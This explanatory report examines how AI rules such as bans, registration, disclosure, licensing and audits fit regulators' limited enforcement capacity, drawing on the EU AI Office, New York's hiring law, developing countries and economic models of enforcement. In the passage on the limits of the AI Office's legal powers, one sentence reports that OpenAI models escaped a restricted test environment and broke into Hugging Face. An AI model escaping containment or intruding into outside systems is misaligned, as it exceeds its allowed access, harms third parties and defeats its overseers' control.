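# Matching AI rules to how much a state can actually enforce

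## What does each kind of AI rule ask of a regulator?

To limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI), governments can use the same kinds of rules they use for medicines, banking and pollution. They can ban an activity, or require firms to report their products to the state, publish information, get permission first or have their products checked against a standard. Each kind of rule gives the regulator a different job, and some of these jobs take far more people and expertise than others. This matters most when the regulator is small, as it may be in a rich state with a new AI office or in a state with little administrative capacity of any kind.

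A rule that nobody can enforce may reassure the public without protecting anyone. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that such a rule may be worse than none because it creates an "illusion of oversight" and imposes costs on firms that obey while bad actors ignore it.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, for example, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets out. Six months after the law took effect, researchers could find only nineteen published audits, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them,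 so the low figure could mean that many broke the law or that many read its definition narrowly to suit themselves. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

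### The four steps of enforcement

Enforcement capacity is the staff, skills, information, money and legal power that a regulator can use to find violations, prove them and impose penalties. A regulator is thin when its enforcement capacity is small relative to the rules it must enforce, so even a large agency can be thin if its mandate is broad enough.

To enforce a rule, a regulator must know whom it covers, detect a violation, prove it, and impose a penalty. New York City's agency had trouble with the first step because Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated employment decision tools to publish audits and notify candidates but does not give the city a list of those employers.

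Detection depends on how much the regulator can see from outside. Curl and Rozenshtein write that a regulator can easily verify whether a developer has submitted a model for review before release, but needs whistleblowers, audits or investigations to find out whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises.

Violations are easiest to prove under a bright-line rule, such as a fixed limit, because anybody can see without judgement whether it has been broken. AI law has few of these. New York City comes fairly close. Its auditors compute an "impact ratio", the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool picks 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.6. The arithmetic is simple, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave open whether the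 audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it. Compliance with broader laws is harder still to establish. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites critics who expect compliance with the European Union's AI Act to be difficult or even impossible to measure, because there are no agreed benchmarks for things like bias and interpretability.

A regulator needs legal power to impose penalties, and expertise cannot replace it. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, among eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only one has a body that can act on its findings, the European AI Office. Penalties also have to deter. Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and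 infer that money spent on detection may do more good than higher fines. The underlying research concerns crime, and a company with a legal department may respond more to a large fine than a criminal does to a long sentence, but the company still has to expect to be caught.

### Five instruments

A ban forbids an activity outright. Registration requires a firm to tell the state that it or its product exists and to provide basic facts, but not to wait for permission. Disclosure requires a firm to publish or report information about itself or its products. Licensing requires a firm to get the state's permission before acting; permission for a single product is usually called approval. An audit checks a firm or product against a standard, and is done by the state or by a third-party auditor, which is neither the state nor the firm being audited.

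Many proposals apply these instruments only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers often identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for the harm a rule is meant to address. The European Union, for example, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*). A model evaluation is more direct but takes more work. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives a novice useful help with a dangerous pathogen.

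These rules differ most when the regulator does nothing. Officials can still consult an unread registration after an accident. An unprocessed licence application keeps the product off the market, unless the law treats silence past a deadline as consent, in which case the product can be sold without review. An unread audit changes little unless the firm chooses to fix what the auditor found.

| Rule | What the regulator must know | When its work falls | If the regulator does nothing |
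|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | What counts as the forbidden act, and who is committing it | Mostly after the act | Willing firms stop, others carry on |
| Registration | Which firms and products are in scope, and whether entries are true | Filing before release, checking at any time | A record remains |
| Disclosure | Which facts to demand, and whether they are true | Mostly after release | Outsiders can still use the information, true or false |
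| Licensing | What makes a product safe enough | Before release, and again after major updates | The product waits, or goes out by default |
| Audit | Which standard applies, and whether the auditor is competent and independent | Usually after release | Little changes |

### How feasible each one is

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a 2024 law review essay from Stanford, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four of these instruments, leaving out the ban. They call a rule technically feasible if engineers have an agreed way to do what it requires, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to develop it and carry it out. They wrote mainly about the United States and set aside whether Congress would pass such rules. Much of their evidence comes from older regulation, so it is better at showing where AI rules are likely to fail than how often they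 will.

Disclosure rules require the least from the state. Firms gather and publish the information, and an official who knows little about language models can still order developers to share whatever is "material". Lawmakers can also agree on these rules more easily. Even if they disagree about whether the harms of police facial recognition outweigh its benefits, and so can't agree to ban it, they can still agree that the public should know about its use.

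Some of the information a state wants disclosed may not exist, because developers often cannot foresee a system's impacts and researchers do not agree on how to explain a model's predictions. Someone also has to check the information that is disclosed. American regulators stopped randomly sampling food labels, and Congress's audit office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of some 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The federal government did little better at disclosing its own AI uses. After a 2020 order directed agencies to publish inventories of them, at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and the border agency left out its facial scanning, which it refused to classify as AI.

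It is unclear whether disclosure can work without enforcement. Guha and colleagues cite a study of financial reporting rules that found the benefits concentrated in places that tightened enforcement at the same time. They also cite a study of hedge funds that found benefits without such enforcement where investors were sophisticated. If that pattern carries over to AI, disclosure should help a bank buying an AI system more than a job applicant screened out by one.

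With registration, the information goes to the government, and the main technical difficulty is deciding who must register. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure them. Capabilities also grow after release, as users retrain a model, prompt it better or connect it to other software, so a model that was exempt at first may later need to be registered. A threshold based on training compute is easier to apply, but Guha and colleagues doubt that compute will keep tracking capability as better algorithms let smaller models catch up.

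Their institutional worries are volume, evasion and false entries. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 120,000 when they wrote, and even a small fraction of those could overwhelm an office. The volume depends heavily on where the legislature draws the line, though, since a register confined to frontier models would list the products of a few firms. False or missing entries are harder to avoid. American law makes sponsors of clinical trials record their results in a federal database, and late reporting can cost thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. New York City's list of the AI tools its agencies use has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a state audit that found the city relies on those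 agencies to report themselves. A city spokesperson replied that the latest list had a record number of entries, but that doesn't show whether any tools are missing.

Even so, registration is useful when checks are weak. It identifies each system, so officials can tell which accident reports concern the same product and which developer to call. Guha and colleagues also point to evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, which suggests that having to file can itself improve a firm's internal habits.

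Guha and colleagues have the strongest doubts about licensing. It requires the state to define a safe product in advance. Car regulators can do this because crash tests imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use to imitate. The state must also decide whether developers need to apply again after each update. The agency needs people to judge applications, monitor licence holders and revoke licences, and it cannot easily enforce its rules against developers abroad. Medical devices are a partial counterexample, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 AI products by October 2022. But those products had defined uses and the agency had long experience, and Guha and colleagues doubt that its methods and timelines would suit frontier models. They add that if only large firms can afford the process, licensing acts as a partial ban on everyone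 else.

Audits depend on standards, which take a long time to make. The US government began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986, yet full ten-finger collection at visa posts and airports began only in 2008. Without clear standards, competent people reach different answers. Health inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. Auditors may also lack independence. HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and it released the report only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Guha and colleagues still think third-party audits could let a government verify companies' claims without drastically increasing its own staff, provided that a public body oversees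 the auditors.

### Why the labels mislead

The same essay warns that these categories overlap in practice. A rule that requires developers to publish fairness statistics also makes them audit themselves. A disclosure duty can be so expensive to meet that it works as a ban. An audit that officials must review before release is in effect a licence. American law calls pesticide approval "registration", though it involves a detailed weighing of costs and benefits. New York's Local Law 144 combines a ban, an audit and a disclosure duty. According to Gao and colleagues, China's algorithm registry requires developers to pass a security self-assessment as well as file information.

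A regulator with little capacity can therefore judge a rule by whether an official must make a decision before a product can be released. A rule that requires this will need expert staff from its first day, whatever its title. Otherwise, the expert work can wait or be limited to a few cases.

### Two kinds of sequencing

Sequencing is the order in which a state introduces different kinds of rules, or applies one rule to different groups of firms. The two choices are separate. American arms export law puts the rules in order. Manufacturers must register with the State Department, and they generally cannot apply for an export licence until they have. Registration alone gives them no right to export. Securities law distinguishes between firms, with lighter disclosure duties for smaller companies. Medical device law does both. All manufacturers register and list their devices, while devices with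 a higher risk of injury also face controls such as approval before sale and factory inspections.

Prioritizing some firms saves a regulator work only if it can easily and correctly identify them. A 2023 Senate bill from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, which it defined by monthly users and annual sales, both easy to count. But Guha and colleagues show that a company can launch a transformative model without any prior market power, using the example of OpenAI, which was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

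Putting some rules first can leave other risks unregulated in the meantime. Guha and colleagues would begin by improving what the government knows, mainly through adverse event reporting, in which firms and users tell the state about accidents and near misses. Reporting needs little technical or institutional capacity, but most of what the state learns from it comes after something has gone wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that learning from harm lets lawmakers calibrate their rules, but argue that prevention is worth more when the harm is fast or irreversible. A state that mainly fears biased hiring software can probably collect reports first, while one that mainly fears an AI-assisted pandemic has reason to want some check before release, even with very few people to run it.

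## How much can AI regulators enforce today?

The European Union is the best place to compare AI rules with regulators' ability to enforce them. Its AI Act is broad and binding, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. At first, the European Commission's AI Office could only ask these developers to comply. It has been able to compel them since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

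### Powers and people in Brussels

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate. The Office can demand documents, such as a model's technical documentation. If the documents leave questions open, or if an independent panel of scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access down to the source code. When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or take it off the European market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises, make them binding and close the case, which should take far less work than a contested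 case.

Only a fraction of the AI Office's staff use these powers. Days before they took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher figure, telling a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That unit and the one for regulation and compliance together had 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). McNeil (2026) mentioned 38 additional people, who may be part of the same expansion, in the Associated Press story *Brussels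 responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

Whether 36 people are too few depends on what they have to do. If a dozen companies make models that fall under the strictest rules, the unit has three people per company, enough to read what each one sends in but probably not enough to rerun its safety tests. In November 2026 a group of think tanks, members of the European Parliament and researchers made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to learn to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and test results. An earlier open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech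 news brief. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, recommended the same number as a minimum for supervising general-purpose models in a report that Christoph cites.

Besides AI models, the AI Office now also oversees AI systems that developers build on their own models, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission was still consulting on the procedure for such cases in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* appeared.

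### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, and he thinks the requests were harder to answer than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including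 how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

No fine or formal finding of a breach appears to have followed. The signers of the November letter were still urging the Commission to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. But four months is a short time. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined none of the early targets in the first year. The team behind those cases was also larger and had years of experience in competition law.

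A small office can save effort by letting others find violations. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can also call on a panel of 60 outside scientists. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective as a result, with companies more likely to face a complaint than a random audit. Relying on complaints should work better for catching an unlabelled chatbot, which any user can spot, than a skipped safety test.

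More staff would not solve every enforcement problem, because even a unit of 160 would be limited by its legal powers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that describes the incident as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

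### Twenty-seven governments, few authorities

Member states enforce most of the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that each state must name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks products after they go on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority appoints the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. States had to name both by 2 August 2025.

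Most EU governments missed the deadline for naming their AI Act authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a majority were behind schedule a week beforehand. Six weeks after the deadline, the Commission's list showed a single point of contact, the simplest thing a state had to name, for only seven of the 27 states. They were Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, according to Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*. By March 2026 the list had grown to eight. A broader count by artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine states had named both kinds of authority, twelve had partly done so, and six had named none.

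Naming an authority is also much easier than equipping one. Ireland was among the first to be ready, after giving the work to some 15 existing bodies, and France plans to involve 14. Poland chose to create one new commission instead. Króliński (2026) reports the government's reasoning in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. AI specialists are scarce, so having every regulator hire its own would be wasteful and make ministries compete for the same few people. A single commission is a sensible way to stretch a small budget, but its staff must understand hospitals, banks, schools and the police. Early drafts also gave the commission its own bureau. After the finance ministry objected to the cost, the February 2026 draft put the staff inside the digital ministry, whose policies the commission is supposed to oversee independently.

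### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The largest part of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, does not apply yet. These include systems used in education, biometrics and migration, as well as AI inside physical products. Stand-alone systems were due to comply in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and gave systems inside regulated products until 2 August 2028.

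The official explanation for the delay is that technical standards were not ready. The Act sets broad goals for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies are meant to turn those goals into technical specifications, but they missed their deadline. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it tied the new dates to the readiness of the standards and of the bodies that would assess products, as Christoph reports. Without standards, firms would have had to guess what compliance meant, and inspectors would have had little to measure them against.

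Understaffing at national authorities explains delays to the Act's rules less well than it first appears to. Enforcement of the Act's prohibitions and of its new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes began on schedule in August 2026, even though national authorities share that work and six states had no such authority in June. The AI Office's powers over models also took effect on time, with 36 people to use them. If a lack of staff had been enough to delay a rule, these should have been late as well. The shortage of officials did make a shortage of assessors more likely in some states, because a state without a notifying authority cannot appoint the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

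Pressure from industry is harder to measure, but it certainly existed early. In July 2025, before the deadline for naming authorities had passed, the heads of dozens of large European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* records that 43 associations wrote to the Commission that month about "growing pressure" to stop the clock. After more than 20 interviews, The New York Times concluded that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, civil society groups objected that the Omnibus was presented as technical but went far beyond technical changes. However, the final package also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which is hard to explain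 as a favour to industry.

The missing standards probably best explain why the date had to move at all. Politics may better explain how far it moved and why the Commission reopened other parts of the law at the same time. The lack of inspectors looks like the weakest of the three causes, although the delay gives governments more time to hire them.

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom has the opposite problem to the EU. Its AI Security Institute has skilled staff but no enforcement powers. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the institute had more than 150 people, against about 30 in the AI Office working on the Act. He was arguing for a bigger Office, so he had reason to choose a comparison that helped his case, but the funding gap was also large. The institute began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to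 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. These are starting sums, so they are a poor guide to what either body can spend now. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

The American federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started even smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. Unlike the Commission, it cannot fine companies. It was designed to test models by agreement with their developers, so, like the British institute, it depends on what companies agree to show it.

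Some American states have assigned frontier AI rules to agencies that already have legal power. In California, the attorney general can sue developers for penalties, and the state's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents. New York placed its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. These agencies already have lawyers, procedures and a reputation for bringing cases. But most of their staff work on other things, so their overall size reveals little about their capacity in AI. A lawyer experienced in suing companies over false statements could probably prove that a developer failed to publish a required document, but proving that its safety testing was inadequate would take a different kind of expert.

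### Plans without offices

The gap is wider in states with little administrative capacity of any kind. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) draw on their years in Bangladesh's civil service. Bangladesh's AI policy, published in early 2026, would have seven bodies regulate AI, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, and give an oversight committee court-like powers. The country's income per person is about US$2,800, and its main government databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the new bodies, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of whom have no background in machine learning.

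Other countries have announced institutions that do not yet exist. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet approved it only in February 2026, and the Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy has not opened. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI ethics council, which the country still lacks. Rwanda approved its policy in April 2023 and estimated that carrying it out would cost US$76.5 million over five years. By the end of 2023 it had raised US$1.2 million, less than 2%. The shortfall may have narrowed since then, but Rwanda's Responsible AI Office had not opened by April 2026 either.

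Rwanda's government has been active even though its AI office is empty. The share of Rwandans using the internet rose from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024, and the country's policy concentrates on particular problems such as access to healthcare. Rwanda has arguably made more progress on what AI governance depends on than on AI governance itself.

The funding and designs for these plans often come from abroad. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh worked with Germany's development agency and with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture body. Nigeria's 2025 strategy drew on a Google report that recommended putting cloud services first, and Google committed US$2.1 million to developing the strategy. Chowdhury and Das see an obvious conflict of interest in Google's role. They accept that the foreign agencies have real expertise, but object that borrowed designs require staff and systems that the countries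 adopting them don't have.

### Copied institutions and premature loads

*Building State Capability* (2017), by the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, explains how such gaps arise and why they last. The book is about public services in poor countries generally, not AI. One of its central ideas is isomorphic mimicry, a term borrowed partly from biology, where a harmless snake may be safe because it looks like a poisonous one. Similarly, a government can copy the visible form of a successful institution, such as its law, name and organization chart, without being able to do what that institution does.

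Mimicry persists because donors, investors and the compilers of international rankings can easily check whether a country has an AI law or a regulator, but not whether the regulator would catch a biased credit-scoring system. A government can therefore get much of the reward just by passing the law or setting up the agency, and the pressure to make them work goes away. Reformers inside the government are then worse off than before, since their superiors can point to the new agency as proof that the problem is being dealt with.

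The other idea is premature load bearing, which means giving an institution more work than it can handle yet. For example, a new AI office with twelve officials might have a legal duty to review every high-risk system in the country. As applications pile up and companies press for answers, officials begin to approve some without a proper review, perhaps for firms with good connections. Soon everyone knows that the office doesn't follow its written procedure. On this view, an overambitious law can leave a state less able to regulate than before, even after the staff shortage ends, because new officials join an office where ignoring the rules is normal.

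Much of the AI record fits this account but doesn't prove it. A new institution nearly always looks like mimicry at the start, since it has a name and a legal basis before it has staff. Ghana's missing office could be mimicry or could just be late, and nobody can tell which by looking at it in 2026. The EU's national authorities were also late, and few people would describe Denmark or Germany as imitating a state. How officials handle actual cases would be better evidence, but most of these offices have not had any.

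### Can the law come first?

A serious counterargument is that states seldom build enforcement capacity before they need it. Finance ministries do not fund inspectors before there are rules to enforce. A law creates duties that justify new posts, and companies that have to comply start asking for guidance that someone must write. A state that waited until it had enough AI experts before passing a rule might wait forever, because the experts would take jobs elsewhere.

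The AI Office gives this reply some support, because its staff grew after the law passed. Voss counted about 85 staff there in early 2025, and the Commission now reports more than 140. The number working on enforcement has risen from about 30 to 71, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs. The Act also helped by delaying penalties until a year after the duties began. Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Office did not have to run formal investigations until August 2026, so it could hire and learn while working with companies informally. A state worried about giving an institution too much work too early could copy that delay more easily than it could build a similar office.

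The evidence from poorer countries contradicts the reply less directly than it seems to. Ghana, Rwanda, Indonesia and Bangladesh published strategies and policies, which create few duties that a court could enforce. Their offices may be empty partly because no law required anyone to fill them. Chowdhury and Das think unregulated AI is already doing harm, so they don't want these countries to wait, but they want a single funded regulator to come before ambitious rules.

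Poland shows that a binding legal duty does not guarantee funding. EU law obliged it to create an authority, but its finance ministry still refused to pay for an independent bureau. The AI Office could grow because the Commission had money and could advertise posts. Legal duties seem to bring in staff when the treasury can afford them and somebody outside the government can insist. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to carry out EU law. Rwanda's plan has no equivalent outside enforcer, and even with a new statute the country would need to find most of the US$76.5 million.

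## Which rule is best when enforcement is costly?

A government that can't soon hire more officials can still choose rules that take fewer officials to enforce. Economists' traditional advice is to tax a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does. Firms that gain more from the activity than the tax will pay and carry on, and the others will stop, so officials don't have to work out how much each firm gains. But this assumes the state can collect the tax.

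### A tax, a limit or nothing

In 2001 the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer published a model without that assumption. They compared a tax with a flat limit, which in their simple model shuts the activity down and so amounts to a ban. An enforcer gets a benefit, A, from each conviction, such as a promotion for an official or the end of a neighbour's building work for a private person. Proving a violation in court costs the enforcer c. Anyone can see a breach of the limit for free, but firms can hide unpaid taxes, so finding them costs a further K.

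Enforcers act only when they gain from it. If A is greater than K + c, they will enforce the tax, which is then the better rule because it lets the most valuable activity continue. If A is between c and K + c, they will enforce the limit but not the tax. If A is below c, they won't take anyone to court, and no rule has any effect.

Suppose 30% of firms gain 150 from some activity and the other 70% gain 20. Each firm that takes part causes harm of 100, so society is better off if only the high-gain firms take part. Set c and K at 10 each and the fine at 400. Without enforcement, all firms take part. Their average gain is 59, and subtracting the harm of 100 leaves a loss of 41 per firm.

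If a conviction is worth 50 to an enforcer, it is worth spending 20 to find and prove an unpaid tax. A tax of 100 drives out the low-gain firms, while the high-gain firms stay and produce 50 more than the harm they do, for an average gain of 15 across all firms. If a conviction is worth only 15, enforcers would lose 5 on every tax case, so nobody checks, nobody pays, and society is back at −41. Enforcers would still gain 5 from prosecuting a breach of the limit. Since the fine is more than any firm gains, every firm stops and the result is zero, which gives up what the high-gain firms could have produced but is much better than −41. If a conviction is worth 5, even a visible breach isn't worth taking to court.

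| Value of a conviction to the enforcer (A) | Result with a tax | Result with a limit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 0 | Tax |
| 15 | −41 | 0 | Limit |
| 5 | −41 | −41 | Neither works |

Some firms cheat even when the tax works. When A is 50, an enforcer spends 10 to check a firm and nets 40 for catching a cheat, so checking breaks even when a quarter of the producing firms cheat. The model settles there, with K/(A − c), or 10/40, of them cheating. The 2001 working paper calls this fraction the share who pay, but its algebra makes it the share who cheat. If it were the share who pay, rewarding enforcers more would mean fewer firms paying the tax. Enforcers check a quarter of the time, because a firm is then indifferent between paying 100 and running a one-in-four risk of a 400 fine. The welfare figures leave out the cost of enforcement, but counting it would only lower the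 15 to about 14.

The argument for a crude limit depends on the activity doing more harm than good when nobody controls it. If 70% of the firms were high-gain, leaving them all alone would be worth 11 per firm, and a limit that shut them down would be worse than no rule. So a regulator with little enforcement capacity has a better case for banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images than for banning all hiring software, even if it could enforce both bans equally well.

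The case for limits also depends on K being large, which may be less true for AI companies than for small shops. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that tax authorities already have audit systems, and records on many AI firms that they can use to check filings. In the example, if those records cut K from 10 to 4, enforcers with a reward of 15 would find tax cases worth bringing. Four-fifths of the producing firms would cheat, but the risk of the fine would keep the low-gain firms out, and the result would rise from 0 to 15. However, tax records contain sales and profits, not harm, so a tax on revenue would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

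A state could also keep the tax and pay enforcers more, for example by rewarding whistleblowers. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that this sometimes works but warn that larger rewards also encourage people to bring bad cases, which raises the risk of punishing innocent firms.

### Violations that outsiders can see

Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of a law against selling liquor on Sundays. If the state taxed Sunday sales instead, shops could record them as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch them. Under a ban, an inspector only has to drive past to see whether a shop is open. Anyone else can see this too, which matters more for a regulator with few staff, because residents and rival shops can do most of the detection. Neighbours report illegal building in the same way, although they would not know whether the builder had paid the city for the nuisance.

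Bright-line rules also make it easier to supervise the enforcers, since a superior or a judge can quickly check whether an official applied the rule correctly. For similar reasons, Shleifer and two co-authors recommended bright-line rules for Russia's legal reforms in the 1990s. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that weak governments could go further and write such rules but let private parties enforce them.

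However, outsiders must be able to see the violation, and a clear rule does not guarantee that. Hunting limits are a standard example of bright-line rules, but much poaching happens where nobody is watching. A 2025 review, *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, lists difficult detection, scarce resources, weak political will and offenders' ingenuity among the reasons deterrence often fails in conservation. Most of what a frontier developer does happens on its own servers, where employees are the people best placed to notice a violation. New York's hiring law has a milder version of this problem, since applicants usually can't tell whether an employer uses a tool that needs an audit.

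A compute threshold is a bright line, but it also has to stay in the right place. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that enforcement gets harder if smaller models catch up with larger ones, because more developers can then break the rules.

### Why a stricter rule can protect less

A regulator can also make a rule easier to enforce by requiring less. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a review of research on enforcement, starts from the condition that a firm will comply only if compliance costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. If officials inspect one firm in ten and the fine is 5, the expected penalty is 0.5, so any firm with higher compliance costs would rather take the risk.

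In 1979 the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser concluded from this that an agency short of enforcement resources should usually set a laxer standard. Suppose a standard of 1 means full protection, 0.7 means 70% of it, and the expected penalty for violations is 0.5. Each firm's compliance cost is the square of the standard times a number that is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 1, so each extra bit of protection costs more than the last. At a standard of 0.7, the firm with the highest costs would pay 0.49, just under the expected penalty, so every firm complies and total protection is 0.7. At a standard of 1, costs run from 0 to 1, only half the firms comply, and total protection falls to 0.5. The best standard is about 0.71, the highest one that every firm will still meet.

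This advice depends on the fine being the same for a firm that narrowly misses the standard and one that ignores it. *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) shows that the advice can change when the penalty is structured differently. Suppose the expected penalty equals the firm's shortfall, so that a firm 0.3 short expects to pay 0.3. Firms that violate the standard then still do part of the work, and raising the standard from 0.7 to 1 increases total protection from about 0.67 to 0.85. However, graduated penalties need more enforcement capacity, because officials have to measure how far short each firm fell, not just whether it did.

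Graduated penalties can also backfire if firms can fight them. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm can reduce its fine either by cleaning up or by paying lawyers. A stricter standard makes the firm's violation larger and raises its fine, so hiring lawyers saves it more money. The lawyers then reduce the penalty for every unit of pollution, and the firm cleans up less than before. This result depends on the particular form of Kambhu's equations, but the trade-off between complying and contesting fines seems realistic for AI companies with large legal departments facing an enforcement office of a few dozen people.

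Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, apply similar reasoning to whole countries. Stricter laws need more enforcement, which takes tax revenue and honest officials, so in their model the best standard is stricter where income per person is higher and corruption is lower. They also report that actual environmental standards follow this pattern across countries. But the pattern could have other explanations, such as richer people caring more about clean air.

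A laxer standard makes sense only if partial protection is worth something. A factory that removes 70% of its soot achieves most of the benefit, but a laboratory that takes 70% of the steps needed to prevent the theft of a dangerous model may get no protection at all. If only full protection helps, a standard of full protection that half the firms meet is better than a 70% standard that they all meet.

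### Inspecting past violators more often

Sometimes the largest fine the law allows is too small to make compliance the cheaper choice, even with frequent inspections, yet many firms still comply. In a typical year, Connecticut's environmental regulators issued notices for about 800 pollution violations but fined only 21 violators, an average of $221 each, according to figures Heyes takes from the economist Winston Harrington. Harrington's 1988 explanation is that regulators can treat firms differently depending on their records. Firms with a good record get few inspections and small fines. A firm caught violating moves to a watch list, with more inspections and larger fines, and can leave it only if an inspector finds the firm complying.

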